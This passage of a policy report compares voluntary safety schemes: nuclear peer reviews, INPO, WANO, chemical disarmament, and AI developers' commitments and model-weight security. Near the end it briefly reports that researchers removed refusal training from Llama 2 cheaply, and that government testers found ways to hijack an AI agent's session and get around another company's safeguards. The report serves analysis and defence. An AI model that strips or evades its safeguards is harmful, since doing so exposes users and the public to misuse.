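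The fences and detectors stayed when the Americans left, but Bunn had warned for years that Russia might not budget enough to maintain them. Since 2014, outsiders have had almost no way to check whether it does. Russia holds 871 tonnes of fissile material, nearly half of the world total, so this is now the largest gap in what outsiders can see, in the country where voluntary assistance had its largest success.

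### What the summits changed

While American teams were still working in Russia, President Barack Obama tried to get other states to act through four Nuclear Security Summits, in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Each leader brought promises about what their own country would do, and the next summit served as a deadline, but the leaders signed no treaty.

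The most tangible result was that some states gave up all their HEU. Ukraine promised to do so in 2010 and sent away the last of it in March 2012. Hiroshima for Global Peace credits the summits and earlier American efforts with clearing South America, Central Europe and South-East Asia of high-risk nuclear material. By 2025, 34 countries and Taiwan had eliminated their civil HEU.

A state that has given up all its highly enriched uranium (HEU) no longer has any to guard, like a hospital that has given up its caesium. The security gain is larger than the tonnage alone would indicate, because there is one fewer country where a thief could steal HEU.

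But only states willing to part with their material gave it up. South Africa has kept roughly 220 kg of HEU from its dismantled weapons programme despite American requests to give it up. It stores the uranium at Pelindaba, where armed intruders broke in and shot a worker in 2007. Belarus agreed in 2010 to surrender its HEU and suspended the arrangement the next year after the United States imposed sanctions. Neither state faced a formal penalty, since participation was voluntary.

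The summits were also meant to make peer review routine. In The Hague, 35 states signed the joint statement "Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation", which the IAEA later circulated as INFCIRC/869. They committed to meet the intent of the agency's security recommendations and to invite peer reviews periodically. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel were among the first signatories, and China and India joined in 2016. Russia and Pakistan did not sign. North Korea and Iran did not attend the summits.

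Self-selection makes it difficult to credit the pledge with much, since among nuclear-armed states it mostly recorded what some were already doing. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had each hosted a mission before they signed. China had asked for one by 2016, when Nilsson and colleagues wrote, and received it in 2017. India and Israel have signed but have no publicly known mission. The pledge also set no fixed timetable. Nilsson and colleagues recommended a mission every four to six years, but the United States went eleven years between missions.

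The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, gives a more favourable account. It reports that during the summit years more countries asked for peer reviews, the IAEA's security office gained funding and status, and the number of states bound by one of the main conventions more than tripled. These were real gains, and some smaller states might not have acted without a summit to prepare for. The article also notes that hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium remain in 22 countries.

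Russia attended the first three summits but announced in late 2014 that it would not attend the last. It objected that the hosts had too much control over the agenda and argued that the IAEA should lead such work. The complaint may have had some merit, but Russia owned nearly half the material and its absence meant it played no part in the final round of promises.

NTI's 2023 index gives a rough comparison of the states inside and outside these efforts. Pakistan, India, Iran and North Korea took the four lowest places for protection against theft among 22 states with weapons-usable material. Pakistan and India attended the summits, so attendance alone did not ensure a good score. None of the four is publicly known to have hosted recent IPPAS missions, while most of the frequent hosts rank in the upper part of the index.

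That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because NTI awards points for hosting peer reviews, so hosts would rank somewhat higher even if the missions changed nothing. Hosts also tend to be stable, wealthy countries that would probably score well anyway. The index does show that the lowest-scoring states are largely the ones outsiders learn least about.

### Whether partial access is worth having

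The best argument for IPPAS is that no stronger review is available. If the IAEA insisted on seeing everything, probably no state would invite it. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let an international body inspect its warhead plants, and some of this secrecy is justified, because a tour could teach other states how to build a bomb. Governments also guard their independence on nuclear security. In 2025 the IAEA's members again passed a resolution calling participation in the main legal instruments "a voluntary and sovereign decision of a state".

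A host can still learn from a partial review. Petteri Tiippana, the head of Finland's nuclear regulator, said in the IAEA account that the 2022 mission had produced excellent recommendations and that Finland was using them to rewrite its nuclear energy law. He also valued being able to talk to foreign experts in confidence, which he thought no other arrangement allowed. The hospital programme relied on confidentiality for the same reason.

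A country may also apply lessons from a civil site to sites the team never visited. Missions often examine national rules as well as buildings, including how the government assesses threats and vets staff. The NNSA, which runs the US nuclear weapons complex, helped host the 2024 mission to the United States. Its officials could apply what they learned to military sites without letting foreigners in. Whether they did is not public, and other countries keep their civil and military authorities further apart.

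Missions can also build trust between rivals. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a Sandia employee led the team that went to China, and the Chinese government later told the IAEA that the recommendations had been beneficial. The magazine also reported that a Russian expert served alongside Americans on a team in Bangladesh. Yet Russia is not publicly known to have hosted a mission itself.

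The argument is weaker when governments use a mission to reassure everyone else. The IAEA's announcements tend to be favourable whatever the team has found. After the 2024 mission to the United States, the agency reported that the country had a "robust" security regime. After the mission to China, Nuclear Engineering International reported the conclusion that the country's nuclear security was strong and sustainable, and noted that the agency had given no details of its recommendations. A neighbouring country cannot tell from such statements which host had a few minor faults and which had serious ones. The unravelling argument, that silence eventually reveals a bad record, cannot work if every host can publish praise and withhold the rest.

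More openness about national rules would help. Nilsson and colleagues point out that findings on legislation and regulation, unlike those on individual facilities, are mostly not secret, and they propose a standard template for publishing them. Eight countries have already published theirs, which shows that publication is practical. Nilsson and colleagues would also concentrate international reviews on national systems and leave most facility checks to each country's own regulator. With about four missions a year, that is probably the best use of the experts' time, but it would mean fewer foreign visits to the sites that hold the material.

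## When voluntary programmes have reached poor performers

The companies that run American nuclear power stations set up their own inspection body, which examines the worst-run stations as well as the best, though no law requires the companies to belong. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at each station, and the heads of all the other companies later see the station's grade. This is far more outside scrutiny than most governments accept for their nuclear material.

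### How INPO covers every station

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its leaders told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that many of them had seen the need within weeks of the accident. Another accident could have turned the public against every station, however well run. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. In *The global nuclear safety regime*, Meserve (2009) makes the same point about the whole world, arguing that each country's nuclear industry depends on the weakest performer elsewhere.

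*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examines INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A third of each inspection team worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. Inspectors watched staff at work and in simulated emergencies, and each inspection took five or six weeks. INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, or about $1.5 million per site, and it matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

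Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. Between 10% and 15% of sites received a 3 or a 4, which would be about seven to ten. An executive whose station had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. The others might then offer to lend staff, since an accident there would hurt them too. INPO kept the grades from the public, but it met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular stations.

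Stations with the best grades also paid less for cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which insures against damage to the stations themselves. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and the oil spill commission expected that the insurer would quickly consider withdrawing its cover. No company had ever left. In the joining model, the risk of losing cover is a penalty for refusal large enough to keep even a station with many weaknesses in the programme.

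The industry's record improved greatly over the following 30 years, with fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and more efficient plants. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because there were no non-member companies to compare with and regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Meserve adds that safer American plants produced electricity more of the time, so many improvements were in the owners' financial interest.

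### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for being able to discipline a bad operator rests largely on the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ran. INPO's own account of the case is less flattering than the usual one, which treats it as INPO's victory. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors, which the company forwarded to the regulator (Austin 1988).

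INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the station a 5, and Pate wrote that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive. INPO sent more letters and brought forward its next inspection, after which the grade improved only to a 4. In June 1986 the regulator, the NRC, fined the company over a series of operators' errors.

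On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. When the company investigated, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. Austin's enclosure gives a different cause. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. They reported what they saw to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. By then, 27 months had passed since INPO's first warning and about 15 since it had given the station its lowest grade, a 5. According to the commission, by 2010 a 5 would trigger a shutdown, but it did not do so at Peach Bottom. Insurance did not force a shutdown either, although the company had agreed in 1984 that its insurer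 should receive every INPO report.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company blamed the operators and drew up a recovery plan that left its headquarters largely unchanged. Pate told the directors in August 1987 that the plan might satisfy the NRC but that any improvement was unlikely to last. INPO rated the station 5 again that autumn. Pate then asked the company to send his criticisms to its insurer, the station's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Several of the company's top executives eventually lost their jobs.

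INPO therefore identified a very poor performer early and described its problems accurately, but private criticism alone did not fix them. Fixing them took whistleblowers, who told the regulator what was happening at night, and the regulator's power to close the station. In other cases persuasion was enough. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in INPO's first 15 years it persuaded some companies to close stations or delay opening them until they had resolved specific safety problems.

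Oversight by both INPO and a regulator can also fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, which GAO called the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear station since Three Mile Island. The NRC investigated and concluded that the company, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to learn enough from earlier problems. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

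### The same model with less behind it

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a worldwide counterpart to INPO. Every operator of a commercial nuclear station belonged, according to Felgate's *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2012). WANO's members all stood to lose from one another's accidents, but it examined much less than INPO did.

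Reviews were slow to reach all the members. The association expected to have reviewed nearly 40% of members' sites by the end of 1998, its tenth year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It later aimed to review every reactor at least once every six years, which the IAEA described as a "long-term goal". In 2011 the association had 170 staff for about 440 reactors. INPO had about 400 staff for 104 reactors, or ten times as many per reactor, although some of INPO's staff accredited training programmes. The worldwide association's chairman told Nuclear Engineering International in 2013 that some reactors had never reported an event to it.

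Before the Fukushima accident, the association's reviews concentrated on how people ran a station. They did not cover its design, emergency planning or readiness for a severe accident, and they included no grades. Felgate, the managing director, listed adding all four among the changes that the association adopted after March 2011, when a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi station and three reactors melted down.

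In 2008 the station's owner, TEPCO, ran preliminary simulations suggesting that it had seriously underestimated the risk from a tsunami. Carnegie Endowment (2012) reports that the company did not follow them up and told the regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. European operators had strengthened their defences after a flood at a French station in 1999, and Japanese operators knew about it. A visiting team that kept to the association's usual subjects could have given Fukushima a good report without asking how large a tsunami it could survive. The station had enrolled, but the examination did not cover its largest risk.

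The association was also relying on a weaker regulator. Bunn and Heinonen (2011) wrote in *Preventing the Next Fukushima* that the accident showed regulators were not independent enough of the industry. They proposed that the IAEA choose a fraction of the world's reactors for more open reviews, because the chance of selection would give the others a reason to improve. A small inspection budget would then influence more reactors, but governments would first have to agree to the visits.

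*Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (Physics Today, 2011) reports that the association's chairman, Laurent Stricker, admitted the industry had been overconfident. The association's members agreed to graded reviews every four years, covering a wider range of subjects. But in February 2012 a South Korean station lost all its power for 12 minutes, and its reactor went without cooling for 19 minutes. Felgate reports that the station manager hid this from the regulator and his own head office. Stricker's *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (2012) lists many obligations of membership, such as hosting reviews and reporting accurate data, but no penalty for neglecting them.

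### The economics of a background threat

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed the role of such penalties in a 1998 paper on voluntary environmental agreements. In their model, a regulator offers a company a voluntary target, and if the company refuses, legislators may impose a compulsory one. The company accepts if

cost of the voluntary target ≤ probability of regulation × cost of regulation

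This probability is the background threat. Suppose fixing a weakness costs 2, and a law would require companies to fix every weakness while the voluntary programme asks them to fix half. A company with 4 weaknesses would pay 4 under the programme or 8 under the law. A company with 20 weaknesses would pay 20 under the programme or 40 under the law.

| Probability of a law | Expected cost of refusing, 4 weaknesses | Expected cost of refusing, 20 weaknesses | Who agrees to fix half | Highest target both would accept |
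|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 24 | Both | 60% of weaknesses |
| 30% | 2.4 | 12 | Neither | 30% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2 | Neither | 5% |

The worst performer is no more likely to refuse than the better one, because the cost of refusing also rises with the number of weaknesses. In the joining model, the holders with the most weaknesses dropped out first. The difference depends on the law costing the worst performers the most. If the law cost every company a flat 20, a 60% threat of it would carry an expected cost of 12 for each, and any company with more than 12 weaknesses would refuse to fix half.

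The last column shows that if a law becomes less likely, the programme can keep all its members by asking for less. At a probability of 5%, everyone might still belong but would fix only one weakness in twenty. Voluntary targets can be cheaper to meet, because members can choose their own methods. If that cut the cost of a repair from 2 to 1.5, a 60% chance of a law would support a target of 80%. Segerson and Miceli concluded that a voluntary agreement could protect the environment better or worse than a law would, depending partly on the strength of the threat and on whether the regulator or the company had more bargaining power.

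A threat against a whole industry is weaker than one against a single company. Suppose there are 26 companies and each refusal raises the probability of a law by 2.3 percentage points. A company with 20 weaknesses avoids costs of 20 by refusing and raises its expected costs from the law by only about 0.9. Every company has a reason to leave the work to the others, even if all prefer the programme to the law. INPO avoided this problem because losing insurance would hurt only the company that left.

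The oil spill commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes with little to back them up. After political opposition blocked rules on the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, the electricity companies offered a voluntary plan and the EPA stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The second example is a voluntary programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2004, which let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Both examples fit the model, but the commission chose them to argue for government oversight, and voluntary rules were not the only cause of either disaster.

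### Who keeps a promise to police itself

Two studies by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel offer more systematic evidence, from companies that reported their own violations to the EPA. Under its audit policy, the agency waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation, reports it promptly (since 2000, within 21 days) and corrects it. The company must also take steps to prevent a repeat, so a report is in effect a promise to police itself.

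Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies kept their promise to regulate themselves, using records from American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to keep their promise.

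That last result supports the concern that voluntary programmes work worst for the holders that most need them. The result on threats complicates Segerson and Miceli's model, which explains why a company signs an agreement but assumes that the company then keeps it. A company that signs to escape punishment may do as little as it can once the threat has passed. Routine inspection, by contrast, continues after the company signs and makes a broken promise easier to detect. At Peach Bottom, two years of criticism produced a series of improvement plans, but the operators carried on as before when nobody was watching.

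The second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), is more encouraging. It found that sites that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these sites less afterwards, and Toffel and Short judged this leniency deserved. But these results are averages over sites that chose to come forward. Together with the earlier result, they give regulators reason to be lenient with volunteers that had good records and to keep inspecting those that did not.

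Neither study was an experiment, so well-intentioned managers may have been more likely both to report violations and to fix them. Both studies also covered companies already subject to a binding law, so they are better evidence about voluntary commitments added to regulation than about commitments that replace it.

### Disarmament under pressure

Governments have also given up dangerous weapons under threat. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libya approached British and American officials about its secret weapons programmes. In October, the two governments intercepted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts for enriching uranium. That December, Libya announced it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It soon let foreign teams remove its nuclear equipment and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

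Historians disagree about why Libya gave up its weapons. It had been looking for a way out of economic sanctions since the 1990s, so the invasion of Iraq may have hastened a decision Libya was already considering. Either way, it faced a penalty for refusing and a reward for agreeing. Even so, its declaration was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found and declared several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

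Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under the threat of air strikes, which the United States was considering after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus the month before. Russia and the United States negotiated an agreement under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried away the last of the declared stock by June 2014.

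Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, soon found that the declaration was incomplete. They detected traces of nerve agents that the declaration did not explain, and Syria later admitted having more facilities, including one for the poison ricin. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been connected with the programme.

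It is hard to call these cases voluntary. Any state may decline to join the convention, but a UN Security Council resolution ordered Syria to give up its weapons, and refusal could have brought air strikes. Libya had somewhat more choice, because it could have continued to live under sanctions. The threats made both governments join and surrender most of what they declared. Making them declare everything was harder, because other states can punish only the concealment they discover. Even so, removing 1,300 tonnes greatly reduced the risk, and inspectors would probably have had no access if Syria had stayed outside the convention.

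### The conditions these cases suggest

Four conditions recur in these cases, though only INPO met all of them.

| Case | Complete list of holders | Shared exposure to one member's failure | Outside verification | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Whole station, every two years | Loss of insurance; attention from the regulator |
| WANO before Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Infrequent, without design | Little |
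| Libya | State known, some weapons hidden | No | Yes, for what Libya declared | Continued sanctions, perhaps force |
| Syria | State known, many sites in doubt | No | Yes, but obstructed | Threat of air strikes |

A complete list of holders is easiest to compile when what they hold is hard to hide. Nobody can run a nuclear power station unnoticed, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could identify every operator from the start, which no programme for fertiliser stores or hidden chemical weapons could do.

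When one member's accident would hurt the others, careful members have a reason to press careless ones, but that does not seem to be enough. Chemical companies had this reason after Bhopal, and Responsible Care still did not make them cut pollution faster. Nuclear operators outside the United States had it after Chernobyl. INPO added a thorough examination of every station and consequences for the company that ignored the results. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these contributed.

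Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, reached a similar view from research on several industries. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, he lists a direct way to punish members that break the rules as the first requirement for an effective programme, followed by clear and impartial checks. He also notes that an industry association may violate antitrust law by punishing its own members. The penalty may therefore have to come from an outsider, such as an insurer, a customer or a regulator.

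Paying holders to take part can sometimes work in place of a penalty, as it did with hospitals that had caesium and with Russia's nuclear sites. But it works only while the holder wants the money, which a profitable company may never need.

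## Which AI developers take part in voluntary schemes

Free cameras and alarms would mean little to the companies that train the most capable AI models. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the top technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. Most frontier AI developers have joined voluntary programmes anyway, so AI does not fit the simple pattern in which careful companies join and the most dangerous ones stay outside.

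A thief would want an AI developer's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. Unlike stealing caesium from a hospital's irradiator, copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft.

### What each scheme asks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government. Each also promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Others signed later, bringing the total to 20 by Longterm Wiki's count, but nobody checks whether the signatories comply.

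The European Union's code of practice has more legal backing. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which also binds companies that don't sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

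In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with it in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The Next Web points out that any of the five companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI cannot block a release.

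The newest scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page document signed by President Trump and the leaders of six companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee everything. The accord set no penalties or timetable. In December the signatories agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

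China has an equivalent of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing, published AI Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what they do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted the following month that these promises closely resembled the ones made in Seoul.

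### Who has joined

The table is current as of December 2026, except for the EU column, which follows the Commission's list as it stood in September. A dash means no invitation to the developer is publicly known.

| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | EU code | CAISI testing | White House accord | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
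| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | Signed | – |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | – |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | In talks in June; no known agreement | Signed | – |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | Signed | – | – | – |
| Zhipu (China) | Signed | Not signed | – | – | Signed |
| DeepSeek (China) | – | Not signed | – | – | Signed |
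| Alibaba (China) | – | Not signed | – | – | Signed |
| Moonshot (China) | – | Not signed | – | – | Unclear |
| Xiaomi (China) | – | Not signed | – | – | Unclear |

Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, was the accord's sixth corporate signatory. The White House's December list names SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX now owns xAI.

Meta is the clearest case of refusal. It rejected the EU code in 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement, and described tense negotiations with the Commerce Department. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) quoted a more hopeful Meta, but no signature has been announced since. Meta was, however, closely involved in the accord. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026)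 cites reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft.

Meta has signed the two Western schemes that let a company assess its own compliance, at least until the accord's auditors start work, and has stayed out of the two that involve a regulator or government tester. The joining model predicts this for a holder that expects to lose from scrutiny. But Meta is only one company, and Microsoft did the reverse. It accepted CAISI's tests and the EU code but did not sign the accord, although its chief executive attended the White House lunch.

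xAI's partial signature is easier to explain, because the company gave its reasons. In The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it says that the code's safety provisions have merit but calls other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Its gap in the table concerns copyright and transparency, which have little to do with weapons or hacking.

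The five Chinese developers could have signed the EU code but did not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that any provider may sign it at any time. They also have no agreements with CAISI, but a Chinese company would be very unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American agency concerned with national security, and the agency has shown no sign of asking. Mistral has no CAISI agreement either, although it signed both schemes that were open to it.

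Some American developers may not know the details of the federal government's planned framework for AI. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that ran the chemical programme, to design the framework, which is also voluntary. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the three agencies would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would see the details. Some smaller firms reviewed the draft, but Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found smaller developers unhappy with the secrecy. The final version was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White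 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A small AI company outside the select group cannot look up the threshold or run the classified tests, so it might build a covered model without realising it. The owners of the fertiliser store in Texas could have found their duties in the Federal Register. Secrecy is useful because developers could more easily train models to pass published hacking tests, which might also teach attackers something. However, it also prevents outsiders from adding a column for this framework to the table.

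### Whether signatories kept their promises

Early participation was poor. In November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's testing institute pre-release access.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the Biden administration on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 specific actions, using the original wording, and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 for each action that its own documents showed it had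 taken, and 0 for each of the others.

Companies scored 54% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Each company could earn three points, one each for describing its cybersecurity for weights, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting staff access. The average equals about eight of the 48 points available across the 16 companies. Eleven companies scored nothing, so Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI must have earned all eight, roughly half of the 15 available to them.

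A company could score zero and still have good security, because Wang and colleagues scored only what companies disclosed, and a company may sensibly keep its defences secret. Several of the eleven, such as Adobe and Palantir, also did not mainly develop large models. Meta's zero is better evidence of its disclosure than of its security, because it was publishing the weights of its main models anyway at the time.

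The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising the White House it would. There is no comparison group like the one for Responsible Care, because AI developers outside a scheme have no duty to publish how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a public report after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell what a company did differently.

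The Seoul signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks is easier to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies that had published such frameworks in 2025. All were among the 20 signatories, so 60% of signatories had published one some months after the deadline. Six of the 12 developers in the table had published one: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Mistral and Zhipu had signed but were not on METR's list.

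### Ranking by capability and openness

The ranking of the most capable developers changes with almost every release, so broad groups are more reliable than exact ranks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Meta and xAI, and then the five Chinese developers. Mistral's models and those that Microsoft trains itself are generally less capable. However, Microsoft also holds the weights of OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own servers, so it matters more than its own models would suggest.

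The three leading developers have signed all four Western schemes. CAISI tests models from all of the five most capable developers except Meta.

Ranking developers by how openly they release model weights gives almost the reverse order. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi publish the weights of their main models. Alibaba and Mistral publish many of theirs and keep others closed. Meta did the most to popularise open weights with its Llama models but has since mixed open and closed releases. xAI has published the weights of some older models, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish those of smaller ones, and Anthropic has published none.

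Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two measures cover different groups of models, but by either one, the developers outside most Western schemes trail the leaders by less than a year on average.

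Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it and small companies adapt it, and means no single firm can cut off its users. But the developer cannot take the weights back if a danger comes to light, or stop others from removing the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed that training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while leaving its general abilities largely intact.

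The EU code's safety chapter reflects this irreversibility. It requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Each more capable open-weight release therefore reduces what signatories have to protect, even if its developer never signed the code.

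### How well developers protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American think tank RAND in 2024, is the usual yardstick for how well developers protect their models from theft. In it, Sella Nevo and colleagues identify 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery, and define five security levels by the type of attacker each should be able to stop.

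| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's intelligence service |
| SL5 | The same service when the theft is a top priority |

An attacker in the last row might have a thousand people and a billion dollars. The RAND researchers thought that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would take years of research and help from national security agencies.

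One useful defence against the theft of model weights is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store them. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to copy a terabyte of weights. Limiting all outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second extends this to more than 11 days, which gives the developer far more time to notice the theft. The limit is practical because users need only the model's answers, which are tiny compared with the weights. It does little to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

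Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of a stricter security standard for its strongest models. It did not claim that the standard would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. In its safety framework, Google has recommended protection roughly matching certain RAND levels for models that reach certain capabilities. Both are the companies' own statements, and there appears to be no public independent assessment that places any of the twelve developers on RAND's scale.

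A security ranking can therefore rank developers only by the public evidence of their security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have disclosed the most, as their scores on the White House voluntary commitments suggest. Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks but less detail about their defences. Very little is public about the other developers. Theft of model weights is no longer a concern for models whose weights have been published.

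In December 2025, reviewers for the safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade, a C+. Google received a C; xAI, Zhipu, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D; and Alibaba received a D−. The index covers safety practice in general and depends heavily on disclosure, so it is a weak measure of how hard it would be to steal from a company. Still, the developers that had joined the most schemes received the best grades. As with nuclear peer reviews, this may only mean that better-run organisations are more willing to join.

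### Security help from governments

American developers can get some government help with security. The NSA's AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, issues guidance on protecting AI systems and works with companies. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among the aims of the June 2026 order, which also calls for agencies to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

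The best-documented cases of developers accepting outside testing concern their products rather than their model weights. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said testers from CAISI and the UK's institute had found ways around its safeguards, which led it to redesign some of them.

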